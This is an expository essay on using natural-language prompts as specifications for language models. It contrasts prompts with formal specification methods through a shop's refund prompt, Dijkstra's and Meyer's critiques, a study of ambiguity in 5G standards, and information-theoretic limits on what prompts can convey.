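# Natural language as a specification language for probabilistic models, and the limits of prompts

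## What a specification, a prompt and a probabilistic model are

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes how probable each possible continuation is. Its developers first train it on a very large body of writing to predict text, and then usually train it further to follow instructions, which makes it an instruction-tuned model. Chatbots, coding assistants and automated customer-service agents run on such models, and people direct them mostly in ordinary language. A prompt is the text that someone gives a model to direct its output. The system prompt is the part of it that a developer writes once and that precedes every conversation.

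A specification states which behaviour of a system is acceptable and which is not. Software engineers write specifications in English, diagrams and mathematical notation, and check finished programs against them. A prompt looks like a specification in English, but the model takes it as input and produces behaviour from it directly. That behaviour is partly random, so the same prompt can yield different replies.

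Most of the definitions in this section use an invented example. An online shop that sells kitchen appliances sets up a customer-service assistant with the system prompt "Be brief, rarely offer refunds, be polite."

### Specifications, formal and informal

A specification can be thought of as the set of acceptable behaviours among everything a system might do. A requirement is a single property that those behaviours should have. For example, "Reply in at most 60 words" expresses one requirement, and its set contains every reply of 60 words or fewer, including rude replies and replies in Latin. Adding another requirement can remove replies from the set but cannot add any.

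A formal specification is written in a language whose syntax and meaning follow fixed rules, so that a machine can check it. Wing's *A Specifier's Introduction to Formal Methods* (1990) defines such a language as a triple, ⟨Syn, Sem, Sat⟩. Syn is the notation and its grammar. Sem is the universe of objects that the notation can describe, such as programs or sequences of events. Sat is a precise rule that determines which objects satisfy each sentence. Wing's simplest example is Backus-Naur form, a notation for grammars. Each grammar is a specification, and the strings it generates are the objects that satisfy it.

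A specification is unambiguous if the triple's Sat relation maps it to exactly one set of objects, and consistent if that set is not empty. Wing concluded that no specification language that includes English is formal, because natural languages are inherently ambiguous.

Anything formal is precise, but a precise requirement need not be formal, as van Lamsweerde pointed out in *Formal Specification* (2000). For example, "at most 60 words" is a fairly precise requirement in plain English. He also noted that a formal specification means nothing until someone explains informally how its terms map onto the world. A shop can't use a formula about refunds until somebody has written down which events in the payment system count as refunds. Formal work therefore still needs natural language, but in a limited role.

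*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) uses formal contracts, each made up of an assumption about the environment and a guarantee about the agent. In its refund example, the assumption is that a policy service supplies valid authorisation information, and the guarantee is that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit. Both are written as formulas in a temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events, and a monitoring program evaluates them against the record of the agent's actions. A program could not evaluate the phrase "rarely offer refunds" in the shop's prompt this way as it stands.

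### A language model as a distribution

Write s for the system prompt, x for the customer's message and y for the reply. The model defines a conditional probability distribution p(y | s, x), which gives a probability to every possible reply, given those two texts. It builds the reply from tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so the probability of a whole reply is a product:

p(y | s, x) = p(y₁ | s, x) · p(y₂ | s, x, y₁) · p(y₃ | s, x, y₁, y₂) · …

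To produce a reply by sampling, the software draws a first token at random according to these probabilities, appends it, computes the probabilities for the next token, and repeats the process until the reply ends. A setting called temperature, T, controls how random the draws are. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose two tokens have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 at T = 1. At T = 0.5 they become about 0.94 and 0.06, and at T = 2 about 0.67 and 0.33. At T = 0, by convention, the software always takes the most likely token.

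In principle temperature 0 makes the model deterministic, but in practice it does not. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the main cause to the load on the server, which a user cannot see or control. A server processes many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because computers round as they add, a different order can give a slightly different sum and eventually a different token.

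Some model developers have withdrawn the temperature setting. Anthropic's *Migration guide* states that Claude Opus 4.7 and later models reject any temperature other than the default, and recommends prompting to guide behaviour instead. It adds that temperature 0 never guaranteed identical outputs on earlier models. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, one developer reports the same kind of error from a small GPT-5 model, though another lists a related model that accepts the setting. Users of models without the setting have to rely on the prompt to manage randomness.

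The output can be more than a single text. An agent, meaning a model that can also operate other software, produces a sequence of proposed actions, their results, and a final answer, which *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) calls a trajectory. If the shop's assistant can issue payments, y includes those payments, so a polite reply accompanied by a payment of the wrong amount is unacceptable.

### Two meanings of "the model meets the specification"

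For a single output, the question has a yes-or-no answer. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent's plan as a finite sequence of actions, which satisfies a safety property if the resulting record of events makes the property's formula true. But the agent might produce a different plan from the same request tomorrow, and the shop's owner cares about all the plans it might produce.

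In the strict sense, a model meets a specification if every output it can produce is acceptable. Plain sampling at a temperature above zero gives every token a nonzero probability, so a model alone will rarely meet a specification in this sense, though a model with a filter that blocks unacceptable outputs might.

In the statistical sense, a model meets a specification if its outputs are acceptable with at least some stated probability. *ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for verifying systems with learned components, defines the probability of satisfying a contract as the sum of the probabilities of all the behaviours that satisfy it. Similarly, if A is the set of acceptable replies, the model meets the specification with tolerance ε when the probabilities p(y | s, x) of all the replies y in A add up to at least 1 − ε. This is usually the only sense available for language models, and *A DbC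 Inspired Neurosymbolic Layer for Trustworthy Agent Design* (2025) likewise concludes that because the models are probabilistic, so is their satisfaction of a contract.

A stated probability also needs a stated population. Suppose the assistant handles 1,000 conversations, of which 10 come from customers whom the shop has charged twice, and it mishandles all 10 and no others. It is acceptable in 99% of conversations overall, but in none of those with customers who were charged twice. Anyone who reports "99%" therefore needs to specify whether the figure holds for each kind of message or only on average.

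"Rarely offer refunds" raises a different difficulty. No single conversation can comply with it or break it, because "rarely" is compatible with either one refund or one refusal. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives a theory of this kind of requirement. It distinguishes properties that each run of a system has or lacks from hyperproperties, which only the system as a whole can have. Its example is the policy "the mean response time over all executions is less than 1 second". No single execution can settle whether the system meets this policy, since a slow one is acceptable if slow ones are rare enough.

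"Rarely" is a requirement of that kind if it is read as a limit on frequency. Its probability is not a tolerance for error, because an owner who asks for refunds "rarely" has not asked for "never". An owner who tolerates one rude reply in a hundred, by contrast, would prefer none. To check a requirement like "rarely", someone has to draw many outputs and count the refunds.

### The refund prompt, line by line

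The shop's prompt has seven words and at least five defects.

"Offer refunds" is ambiguous, meaning that it has two or more distinct readings. To offer a refund can mean to propose one unasked or to agree to one. Suppose a customer writes that a new kettle leaks and asks for the money back. If "offer" means "propose", the instruction does not apply to this customer, and the assistant may pay. If it means "agree to", the assistant should probably refuse. "Rarely" is also ambiguous. It could cap the share of conversations that end in a refund, or it could reserve refunds for serious faults. If a whole batch of kettles leaks, the cap would limit refunds, while the second reading could allow one for every leaking kettle.

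"Brief" is vague, meaning that it has no sharp boundary. A reply of 15 words is brief and one of 500 is not, but the word's meaning doesn't settle whether one of 90 is. The owner could clear up the ambiguity in "offer" by saying what she meant, but she may not have had an exact limit in mind for "brief", and would then have to decide whether 90 words qualifies.

The prompt has no instruction for a customer whose kettle gives off sparks. The assistant could tell her to unplug it, pass her to a member of staff, or discuss only the order. Wing treats such gaps as unavoidable in specifications generally, since nobody can anticipate every situation in which a system will run.

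"Be brief" and "be polite" conflict when the assistant refuses a request, because a polite refusal needs an apology, a reason and perhaps an alternative, which make it longer. Such conflicts are common, and a writer can settle them in advance by ranking the instructions. This prompt doesn't rank them, so its text can justify either a curt refusal or a long, gracious one.

Whether the prompt is inconsistent in Wing's sense, meaning that no reply is acceptable, depends on how the vague words are defined. If "brief" means under 60 words and "polite" means containing an apology, plenty of refusals qualify. If "brief" means under ten words and "polite" requires an apology, a reason and an alternative, few or none do. Because the words are vague, the owner may not discover the conflict until she puts in numbers.

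A structural difference between prompts and formal specifications underlies these defects. In Wing's triple, Sat is defined independently of the system under test, so the result doesn't depend on who built the system. A prompt has no such independent rule. The model that has to follow "be brief" also determines how long a brief reply is, and another model may produce a different length. Anthropic tells developers that Claude Opus 5 gives longer replies by default than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8, and advises them to re-tune their instructions about length when they switch. If the shop made that switch without changing its prompt, its customers could get longer messages.

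### Openness that does harm and openness that does not

Not everything that a prompt leaves open is a defect. The shop's prompt does not settle whether replies begin with "Hello" or "Hi", and the owner would be wasting her time if she settled it. Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend (2026), in *Position*, a paper on why natural language should not fully replace formal languages, offer a way to sort the cases. They call it the ladder of specification, and it orders utterances by the relation between what a speaker says and what the speaker wants. Applied to the shop, the rungs that matter most here are these:

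- **Full specification.** The text states every relevant detail: "Use at most 60 words. Agree to a refund only for a fault that the customer reports within 30 days."
- **Intended but unstated detail.** The owner has a definite wish and relies on shared understanding to convey it. She expects replies in the customer's own language and did not think it needed saying. Wagner and colleagues also put latent preferences here, which a person discovers only on seeing results. The owner may learn that she dislikes exclamation marks after reading twenty replies full of them.
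- **Delegation.** The owner has no particular wording in mind for calming an angry customer and trusts the assistant to find a good one. Some wordings would still be wrong.
- **Real indifference.** "Hello" or "Hi".

The level beyond full specification is deliberate redundancy, such as "a cat, not a dog", which uses more words but lowers the risk of error.

Openness is harmful only when the speaker has a preference, even an implicit one, because an output that doesn't match it is a failure. If the speaker is indifferent, variation is acceptable by design. Wagner and colleagues describe this in terms of constraints, which are yes-or-no tests on outputs. A task has explicit constraints, which appear in the text, and implicit ones, which the user expects but does not state. An output is acceptable only if it satisfies every constraint. They use this framework to develop a theorem about when a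 formal description becomes more efficient than one in natural language.

The ladder is a useful conceptual scheme with roots in linguistics, but it classifies states of mind rather than texts. The words "be polite" leave the greeting open whether or not the owner cares about greetings. Wagner and colleagues recommend that AI systems distinguish indifference from delegation, but a system that has only the prompt will often lack the information to do so, as will the owner when the preferences are latent.

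They use "underspecification" for everything a speaker leaves open, including what the speaker does not care about. The term is clearer if it covers only the harmful cases, where a prompt leaves open something its writer or users care about.

Formal specifications also leave things open, often on purpose. *Programming Really Is Simple Mathematics* (2025) defines a specification as a precondition, which marks the states from which a program may start, and a postcondition, a checkable statement of what must be true of the result. The postcondition is a relation, not a function, so several results may satisfy it. "Return a number whose square is 9" clearly allows both 3 and −3. Wing regards this freedom as a virtue because it lets the programmer choose among methods, and regards unnecessary constraints as a fault. For example, a specification of a set is too restrictive if it also records the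 order in which elements arrived.

"Open" and "imprecise" are therefore separate properties. The formal refund contract is open because it permits any refund up to the authorised limit and any wording of the reply, but a machine can still check whether a given payment is within the limit. "Rarely offer refunds" is imprecise because the line between what it permits and what it forbids is unclear. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) relies on the same distinction, in that a formal specification may be incomplete but must be free of the ambiguities in the natural-language description.

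A formal specification can still omit a requirement that its writer forgot. If the refund contract has no clause against paying the same customer twice, two payments within the limit satisfy it. Wing acknowledged that specifiers leave things out both deliberately and by accident. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* concludes that only the user can check a formal specification against the user's intent, because nobody else knows that intent. Ordinary programmers already work with many such gaps. *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay on AI-written code, observes that they routinely build on other people's software from little more than a short description and a set of unwritten assumptions.

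### Omission, misreading and non-compliance

When the owner finds a reply she did not want, she may not have written what she wanted, the text may have been misinterpreted, or the output may not have matched the text.

An omission is a failure in which the text leaves out something the writer wanted. The shop's owner wanted a member of staff to approve any refund above £50, but never wrote that down. The assistant's reply to a customer is brief and polite, and it gives only one refund that month, but that refund is £400 for a coffee machine and no member of staff approved it.

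A misreading occurs when the text allows several readings and the output follows one the writer did not intend. For example, the owner wrote "rarely offer refunds" to mean that the assistant should not bring refunds up, but the assistant refuses a refund to a customer who asks for one and is entitled to it.

Non-compliance is a failure in which the output violates the plain meaning of the prompt. For example, if the prompt includes "be brief" and the model answers a question about delivery times in 600 words, the output is non-compliant because no sensible reading of "brief" allows an answer that long.

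The distinction matters because each failure needs a different repair. The owner can fix an omission by adding a sentence, and a misreading by rewriting the unclear one. Non-compliance may persist however she rewords the prompt, and she may have to check outputs before they reach customers, or change the model. If she mistakes non-compliance for misreading, she can keep rewriting a sentence that was already clear.

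Real cases can be harder to classify than these definitions imply. A 90-word reply does not clearly follow or break the instruction "be brief". A single unwanted refund is not evidence that the model has broken an instruction that says "rarely", because the owner would need to know the rate over many conversations. What a writer can safely leave out also depends on the model. Anthropic describes Claude Opus 4.7 as interpreting prompts more literally than Claude Opus 4.6, in that it does not silently extend an instruction from one item to another or infer requests that the user did not make. A sentence missing from the shop's prompt could therefore be harmless under the older model but cause an omission once the shop upgrades.

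## The case against natural language in software engineering, and the replies

Long before language models existed, computer scientists argued about whether people should instruct machines in ordinary language. Edsger Dijkstra, a Dutch pioneer of programming methods, made the best-known case against it in a short note from the late 1970s, *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"* (EWD667).

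### Dijkstra's argument

Dijkstra began with programmers' long-standing complaint that computers carry out even obviously mistaken instructions exactly as written. Many people hoped for machines that would reject such instructions. High-level programming languages had helped, because computers could now detect many slips and report an error instead of producing a wrong answer. But computers still followed instructions exactly, so programmers still had to be careful.

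Some people therefore proposed machines that would accept instructions in English or Dutch. Such machines would be far more complicated, but they would take over part of the human's work. Dijkstra objected that this assumes a fixed amount of work to be divided between human and machine. Communicating across an interface is also work, and changing the interface can increase the work on both sides. In *Dijkstra would’ve (incorrectly) HATED vibe-coding*, an essay on AI-assisted programming, Haldar divides this extra work into four tasks: stating what one wants, interpreting it, verifying that the message got through, and resolving ambiguities.

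Dijkstra argued for symbols on the grounds that manipulating a formal text means following only a few simple rules, and that these rules exclude a great deal of nonsense that is almost impossible to avoid in a native language. He described the "naturalness" of ordinary language as the ease with which people use it to make statements "the nonsense of which is not obvious".

To illustrate his point with an invented example, suppose the kitchen-appliance shop adopts the sensible-sounding rule "No refund may be larger than the average refund". Write the refunds as r₁, …, rₙ and their average as m. The rule becomes rᵢ ≤ m for every i. The refunds add up to n·m, so if one were below m, another would have to be above it, which the rule forbids. Every refund must therefore be the same amount, which the owner surely didn't intend. She could still make this mistake when writing a formula, but routine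 algebra would show her what the formula implies, and English has no comparable routine.

Dijkstra also argued from history that Greek mathematics got stuck because it remained verbal and pictorial, and that European mathematics advanced once Vieta, Descartes, Leibniz and later Boole had designed symbols for it. He gave this argument only one sentence, which is too little to establish that a lack of symbols held the Greeks back.

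Dijkstra ended by saying he suspected that machines programmed in native languages would be as hard to build as to use. People have since built them, so the part of his argument that still matters is about use. Even when the machine does more of the interpreting, the person still has to decide precisely what she wants and check that she got it.

### Seven faults in a carefully written text

Bertrand Meyer's *On Formalism in Specifications* (1985) works through an example of a faulty prose specification, which Dijkstra had not done. Meyer had studied industrial requirements documents and sorted their recurring defects into "seven sins of the specifier". He expected some readers to object that such documents fail only because people write them carelessly, so he tested his list on a text that two experts had written with great care and then revised.

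The text describes the small task of breaking a passage into lines, which Peter Naur, a Danish computer scientist, set in 1969 with three rules. A program may break lines only at a blank or newline character in the input, must fill each line as far as possible, and may put no more than MAXPOS characters on a line, where MAXPOS is fixed in advance. Naur published a program with a proof that it was correct, but John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart, who worked on software testing, later found seven errors in it. They blamed the errors partly on the specification, which had no rule for a word longer than MAXPOS or for several blanks in a row. Their replacement specification was about four times as long as Naur's, and Meyer found six of his seven kinds of fault in it.

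| Fault | What it is | Example in Goodenough and Gerhart's text |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Words that carry no information about the problem | "Nonempty sequence" of characters, and close by "one or more" characters, for the same thing |
| Silence | A feature of the problem that the text does not cover | The variable Alarm becomes true after an error, but has no stated value otherwise |
| Overspecification | A feature of a possible solution, not of the problem | A special end-of-text character, needed only because of the programming language Naur had used |
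| Contradiction | Two incompatible definitions of one feature | The input is a sequence of characters, and later a sequence of words and breaks |
| Ambiguity | At least two possible interpretations | Output must be correct "up to the point of an error", which could be the last acceptable letter or the last acceptable word |
| Forward reference | Use of a feature before its definition | "Line" appears before its definition |
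| Wishful thinking | A feature that nobody could realistically check in a solution | None |

Some of these charges are weaker than others. A reader commenting on *On formalism in specifications* (2016), a blog summary with the same title as Meyer's article, pointed out that Goodenough and Gerhart wrote only that the input "can be viewed as" a sequence of words, which is compatible with its being a sequence of characters. Meyer conceded that he might seem pedantic at times, but thought pedantry appropriate because the computer that runs the finished program will be even more pedantic.

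Silence leads to omissions, and ambiguity and contradiction lead to misreadings. The list does not include non-compliance because it classifies only faults in texts.

### What the formal version repairs

The most instructive fault concerns the word "line". Goodenough and Gerhart limited the length of every line and defined a line as the characters "between successive NL characters", where NL is the newline character. This definition excludes the text before the first newline and the text after the last, so both can be any length. A text of a million characters with no newline would satisfy the limit.

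Meyer showed how formal notation exposes the slip. If one writes the definition in symbols, the longest line is the maximum of a set of lengths, and for a text without newlines that set is empty. The maximum of an empty set is undefined, so anyone who checks the formula has to notice the problem. His repair drops the concept of a line and defines only the maximum line length. Write s(k) for the kth character of a text s:

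max_line_length(s) = max { j − i : 0 ≤ i ≤ j ≤ length(s), and s(k) ≠ newline for every k from i + 1 to j }

max_line_length(s) is the length of the longest run of characters without a newline. If the text is AB, a newline and then CDE, the longest run is CDE, with i = 3 and j = 6, so the value is 3. An empty text gets the value 0, since i = j = 0 always qualifies. The requirement is max_line_length(s) ≤ MAXPOS. Meyer translated it back into English as "Any consecutive MAXPOS + 1 characters should include a new_line". The sentence is slightly odd, but it has no exception for the first and last lines.

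The same approach deals with words that are too long. Naur had no rule for them. Goodenough and Gerhart added one, but put it well before the limit on line length that explains it. In Meyer's version, the other definitions imply the theorem that an acceptable output exists if and only if every run of MAXPOS + 1 consecutive characters in the input contains a blank or a newline. If MAXPOS is 10, an input containing the word REFRIGERATOR has no acceptable output, so the specifier knows before anyone writes a program that this case needs an error message.

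A third repair concerns the instruction to place "as many words as possible" on each line. Take the input WHO WHAT WHEN with MAXPOS = 10. The whole text has 13 characters and needs two lines, but WHAT fits on either of them. Meyer replaced the phrase with a function that collects all the permissible outputs and keeps those with the fewest newlines:

FEWEST_LINES(S) = the members of S for which number_of_new_lines is smallest

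Both layouts contain one newline, so both are acceptable. The formal version is still open, but now deliberately and precisely so.

Meyer wanted to translate prose into mathematics and back, not to replace prose with mathematics. He called this method a "formal picnic" in *The Formal Picnic approach to requirements* (Meyer, 2018). The English text he produced with it in this case was twice as long as Naur's and half as long as Goodenough and Gerhart's. By contrast, he said, writers in industry usually try to close every gap by adding explanations, each of which creates new possibilities for confusion, until the document runs to thousands of pages and nobody consults it.

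His method has a drawback besides the effort it takes. Another commenter on the blog summary warned that people given both a mathematical and a prose version will often ignore the mathematics and work from the prose, with its ambiguities.

### Gaps and forks in 5G standards

Meyer's article analyses one toy problem, and he was already an advocate of formal methods. *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?* (Dang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) provides newer evidence from working systems, the standards for 5G mobile networks. These standards define the format of each message in a formal notation, but describe in English what a device should do when it receives one. Manufacturers have to rely on those descriptions to make their equipment work together.

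Dang and colleagues treat a protocol as a set of state machines. Each machine is always in one of a finite number of states, and an incoming message m moves it from a state s to a next state and may trigger a reply. Let Δ(s, m) be the set of next states that the specification allows. If Δ(s, m) has exactly one member, the case is well specified. If it has none, the text has no rule for the case, which they call a gap. If it has two or more, the text permits several behaviours, which they call a fork. They count only cases that can arise in operation and exclude those in which every permitted behaviour has the same visible result.

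Their tool, SpecLens, has a language model read one procedure at a time, together with the clauses it refers to. The model checks separately for ambiguity about whether a message triggers any transition, what effect it has, in what order events may happen, and whether something must eventually happen. It then sets out the behaviours that the text seems to allow. A conventional program, rather than the model, compares those behaviours and ranks the differences by severity.

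The researchers applied SpecLens to 36 procedures from six protocols. One model, gpt-5.4-mini, produced 197 findings, which they checked in two ways:

- Two experts read 157 of the findings against the standards. Both accepted 145, and both rejected only 2. Of the 145, 105 were forks and 40 were gaps.
- For the other 40, the researchers inspected the source code of two independent 5G systems, OpenAirInterface and srsRAN, and confirmed that they handle the case differently.

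This gives the main result, 185 supported findings out of 197. The 145 expert judgements are more direct evidence about the text, because two systems can also differ when one has a bug.

The researchers then used findings from three models to test both systems and found 60 cases in which the systems behaved differently. In 32 of these they took conflicting actions, such as one accepting a message that the other rejected. In one case, a command to end some of a device's data sessions includes the identifier of a session that is no longer active. The standard has no rule for this. OpenAirInterface skips the outdated identifier and ends the other sessions, whereas srsRAN rejects the command and disconnects the device entirely.

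The problem can persist even in older standards. SpecLens found that the much older standards for DNS, the system that translates internet domain names into addresses, require a serial number to increase after an update but don't specify by how much. After one update containing three changes, two DNS servers raised the number by one and a third raised it by three. That difference matters less in practice than the 5G cases.

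The tests were deterministic, so the differences did not come from random output. They arose because engineers had to choose a behaviour that the prose left open. A formal description could have gaps too, but a program could find the missing transitions by checking every combination of state and message. However, the study did not compare prose with a formal version of the same procedures or estimate how many problems SpecLens missed, and it covers only procedures that both systems implement.

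SpecLens cannot distinguish deliberate gaps in a standard from accidental ones, and more capable models also have trouble with this. Dang and colleagues gave whole specifications to two frontier models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, without prescribing a search method. Of the 530 findings, 244 were genuine. Another 185 were choices that the standard deliberately leaves open, which the models reported as failures to specify. In one case, the model quoted the clause that leaves the decision to the network operator.

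### Replies to the case against prose

Haldar accepts Dijkstra's argument for formal notation but thinks it applies mainly to the lower layers of computing, such as operating systems and compilers. Business software has always begun from specifications in natural language. Product managers write down roughly what they want, engineers turn it into code, and the two groups talk until they agree on the behaviour. For many such applications, nobody has a clear idea of correct behaviour at the start, and people discover it while building. Haldar argues that if a complete specification were possible, product managers could hand it over and would not need to speak to the engineers again.

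The essay seems right about ordinary practice, although it offers no measurements. However, it defends prose accompanied by conversation and trial versions, and manufacturers who build 5G equipment separately from the same standard have less of both.

A second reply is that formal specifications can be wrong. Le Charlier and Flener (1998), in *Specifications are necessarily informal*, argued that a specification has to connect a formal program with its informal purpose, so it can't be entirely formal. A formal specification can also be incomplete, like the refund contract with no clause against paying twice. If a specification of sorting requires only that the result be in order, a proof checker such as the one in Dafny, a language designed for verification, would accept a program that always returns an empty list.

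Meyer's repair may be an example of this. He suspected that Goodenough and Gerhart wanted a program to fill earlier lines first, which would allow only WHO WHAT on the first line and WHEN on the second. If he was right, FEWEST_LINES is precise but differs slightly from what they meant. Mathematics made the choice visible, but only Goodenough and Gerhart could have confirmed which option was correct. This reply therefore points to a limit of formal notation, but it does not make prose any more precise.

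Naur later went further and doubted that any document can carry what matters most about a program. *Programming as Theory Building* (Naur, 1985) argues that the main product of programming is a theory in the programmers' heads. By "theory" Naur meant the knowledge that lets a person do something and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Programmers who have the theory of a program can relate each part of it to the outside world, explain why it is as it is, and see how best to change it when demands change. In Naur's view no set of rules could replace this knowledge, because it depends on recognising similarities between situations, and nobody can reduce those similarities to criteria.

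His main example is a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into instructions for a computer. Group A had written one, and group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language. Group B was highly motivated and had the full annotated program, extensive design documents and access to group A for advice. Even so, in several major cases group B proposed additions that would have ruined the compiler's design. These additions ignored facilities that the compiler already had and that the documentation discussed at length. Group A spotted the problems at once and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over the compiler without group A's help, and after about ten years their additions had made the original structure ineffective.

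Naur concluded that rebuilding a program's theory from documentation alone is "strictly impossible". His cases, drawn from his own experience and that of people he knew, show capable readers missing things that were in the documents, but they don't support so strong a claim. If he was even partly right, the shop's owner has a theory of her business that explains when a refund makes sense, and a longer prompt will convey some of it but probably not all.

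The last reply is that a language model differs from the programs Dijkstra was writing about, which carry out nonsensical instructions faithfully. It has learned from a vast amount of human writing and can often supply what a speaker takes for granted. It might well treat the rule about average refunds, for example, as a clumsy request for moderation. This weakens the objection that prose leaves too much unstated, since people leave things unstated all the time and usually understand each other.

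However, shared conventions help only where they exist. The engineers behind OpenAirInterface and srsRAN presumably knew their field's conventions, but they still made incompatible choices about an outdated session identifier. When a model fills such a gap with something plausible, nothing in the text shows whether the writer would have chosen differently. Dijkstra's point about the work of checking still applies, and may apply more strongly, because a plausible guess is harder to notice than an absurd result.

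### Prose that becomes code, and prose that stays prose

In all the older cases, somebody turned the prose into code. Suppose a programmer had built the shop's customer-service system from the owner's seven words. To implement "be brief", she would have had to choose a limit, say 60 words, and write it into the program. That choice would have resolved the imprecision in the prose. The owner could then ask about the limit, a colleague could test it, and it would stay the same until someone changed it. Dang and colleagues could likewise compare two 5G systems because each system's answer to the open question was in source code that they could read and run repeatedly.

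AI-assisted programming keeps this step. A model may write the code from an English request, but people can still inspect and test the resulting program, which is the situation Haldar defends.

A system prompt has no such intermediate product. The model interprets "be brief" afresh in every conversation, and nobody records what limit, if any, it applied. Because that interpretation can vary, testing today's replies only samples what the same words will produce tomorrow. Tools that turn parts of a prompt into automatic checks can restore some of what is missing. A plain system prompt also lacks the protection Dijkstra credited to early programming languages. If two of its instructions contradict each other, the customer will still get a reply, and the owner will usually get no error message.

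## How much of an intention a prompt can carry

The shop's assistant can draw only on the system prompt, the customer's message and what the model learned in training. If the owner wants something that none of them conveys, she will get it only by luck. Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, offers a way to measure how much of her intention reaches the replies. Two papers from 2026 use it to derive limits on prompting. These limits help locate where information gets lost, but neither paper measures how much a real prompt loses, and both limits are easy to overstate.

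### Entropy, mutual information and processing

Suppose the owner has one of eight refund policies in mind, and an outsider considers all eight equally likely. Three yes-or-no questions, each halving the list, would identify the policy, so the outsider's uncertainty is 3 bits. Entropy extends this count to unequal probabilities. If the policies have probabilities p₁, …, p₈, the entropy is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + … + p₈ log₂ p₈)

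With eight equal probabilities, H is 3. If almost every shop has the same policy, so that this policy has probability 0.93 and each of the other seven has 0.01, H is only about 0.56. Entropy is also roughly the average length of the most efficient code for the options, because such a code uses about −log₂ p bits for an option with probability p, giving more common options shorter codes.

Mutual information is the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

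I(X; Z) = H(X) − H(X | Z)

H(X | Z) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Z is known. Suppose four of the eight policies are strict and four are generous, and the prompt reveals only that the owner's policy is strict. The uncertainty falls from 3 bits to 2, so the prompt carries 1 bit about the policy.

The data processing inequality holds that processing cannot add information about the source. If the output depends on the policy only through the prompt, it cannot carry more information about the policy than the prompt does. No model, however capable, can work out from the prompt which of the four strict policies the owner meant. It can still guess, and if the four are equally likely, it will be right a quarter of the time. If nearly all strict shops have the same policy, it will usually be right, because there was little uncertainty to remove. This is why a writer can safely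 leave out what almost everybody wants, such as replies in the customer's own language.

### The steps from intention to output

Wagner and colleagues apply the inequality to a chain of four steps, Y → T → U → Ŷ. Y is the particular output that the user imagines, such as one reply to the customer with the leaking kettle. T is the task, which determines the set of all outputs the user would accept. U is the prompt, and Ŷ is the output that the model generates. The inequality then gives

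I(Y; Ŷ) ≤ I(Y; U) ≤ I(Y; T) ≤ H(Y)

The loss between Y and T is harmless because it removes only details the user doesn't care about, such as the choice between "Hello" and "Hi". Between T and U, details may be omitted or worded ambiguously, which leads to misreadings. Between U and Ŷ, the model may choose the wrong reading or fail to follow a clear one.

*Structured Intent as a Protocol-Like Communication Layer* (2026) uses a shorter chain, from intention to prompt to output, to explain why structured prompts brought outputs closer to what users wanted in its experiments. It presents this as an analogy and computes no information quantities from its data. It also states the assumption behind the inequality, that the model generates its output solely from the prompt. A model that can also read the owner's past emails has a second source of information about her policy. The inequality still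 holds, but the limit is now the information in the prompt and the emails together.

### The crossover theorem

Wagner and colleagues use the chain to work out when a natural-language description is shorter than a formal one. Their answer depends on four quantities, all measured in bits.

The specificity of a task, S, measures how closely the output has to match the one the user imagined. It is defined as the smallest mutual information I(Y; Ŷ) at which the output is almost certain to be acceptable. S ranges from 0, when any output would do, to H(Y), when only the imagined output would. When all outputs are equally likely, S is the logarithm of the number of possible outputs minus the logarithm of the number of acceptable ones. With 1,024 possible outputs and 64 acceptable ones, S is 10 − 6 = 4 bits. The definition makes sense only across a range of possible tasks, because a model that only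 ever had one task could return the same acceptable output every time without any information from the user.

The translation gap, G, is the extra cost of describing one domain in a language that people use for everything. Suppose a program draws four kinds of chart equally often. A code designed for the program needs 2 bits to name one. In a general language that also has to cover other subjects, each kind might have a probability of only 1/16, and an efficient code for that language would need 4 bits. The gap is the difference of 2 bits. In general, if p(y) is the probability of an output in the domain and q(y) its probability in natural language, the gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them:

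G = Σ p(y) log₂ [p(y) / q(y)]

The gap is zero only if the two distributions match. Wagner and colleagues give the example of bananas, which are usually yellow in pictures, although people seldom say "yellow banana" because they assume the colour is understood. They also prove that when many domains share one language, the average gap is larger the more the domains differ.

The remaining quantities are the entropy H(Y) and the redundancy R, which is the number of bits by which a formal description exceeds the theoretical minimum. The theorem then compares two costs:

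- **Natural language** costs at least S + G. The prompt has to carry at least S bits about Y, by the data processing inequality, and putting them into natural language adds the gap.
- **Formal language** costs H(Y) + R. It describes the output completely, so the cost is the same however much freedom the task allows.

Natural language can be shorter only if S + G < H(Y) + R. Rearranging gives the threshold

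S* = H(Y) + R − G

Suppose the entropy is 100 bits, the redundancy 10 and the gap 30. The formal description takes 110 bits, and the specificity threshold is 100 + 10 − 30 = 80 bits. A task with a specificity of 50 bits needs at least 80 bits of natural language, so a prompt could be up to 30 bits shorter than the formal description. A task with a specificity of 90 bits needs at least 120, so the formal description is shorter by at least 10 bits.

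Below the threshold, the theorem shows only that natural language can be shorter. The 80 bits are a minimum, and a wordy prompt for the same task could take 150. Wagner and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that prompting takes more effort in practice because it often needs repeated attempts, while a formal language takes effort to learn. If the formal language is redundant enough, no task can reach the threshold. With 40 bits of redundancy, the threshold would be 110 bits, above the maximum specificity of 100, so natural language could be shorter even for a complete description.

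For evidence, they point to a 2023 study by Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend of people using the image generator Midjourney. Over repeated attempts, users wrote longer and more complex prompts and adopted terms such as "artstation" that seemed to improve the pictures. This fits the idea that more specific prompts take more effort to write. It doesn't establish when a prompt takes more effort than a formal specification, because that would require comparing the effort of specifying the same pictures both ways.

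### Weaknesses in the comparison

In the theorem, the formal language is the output format, so specifying a picture formally means giving the value of every pixel, which amounts to making the picture. But a formal specification can leave choices open, as Meyer's formula for filling lines does, and Wagner and colleagues accept in a footnote that a formal expression may denote a set of objects.

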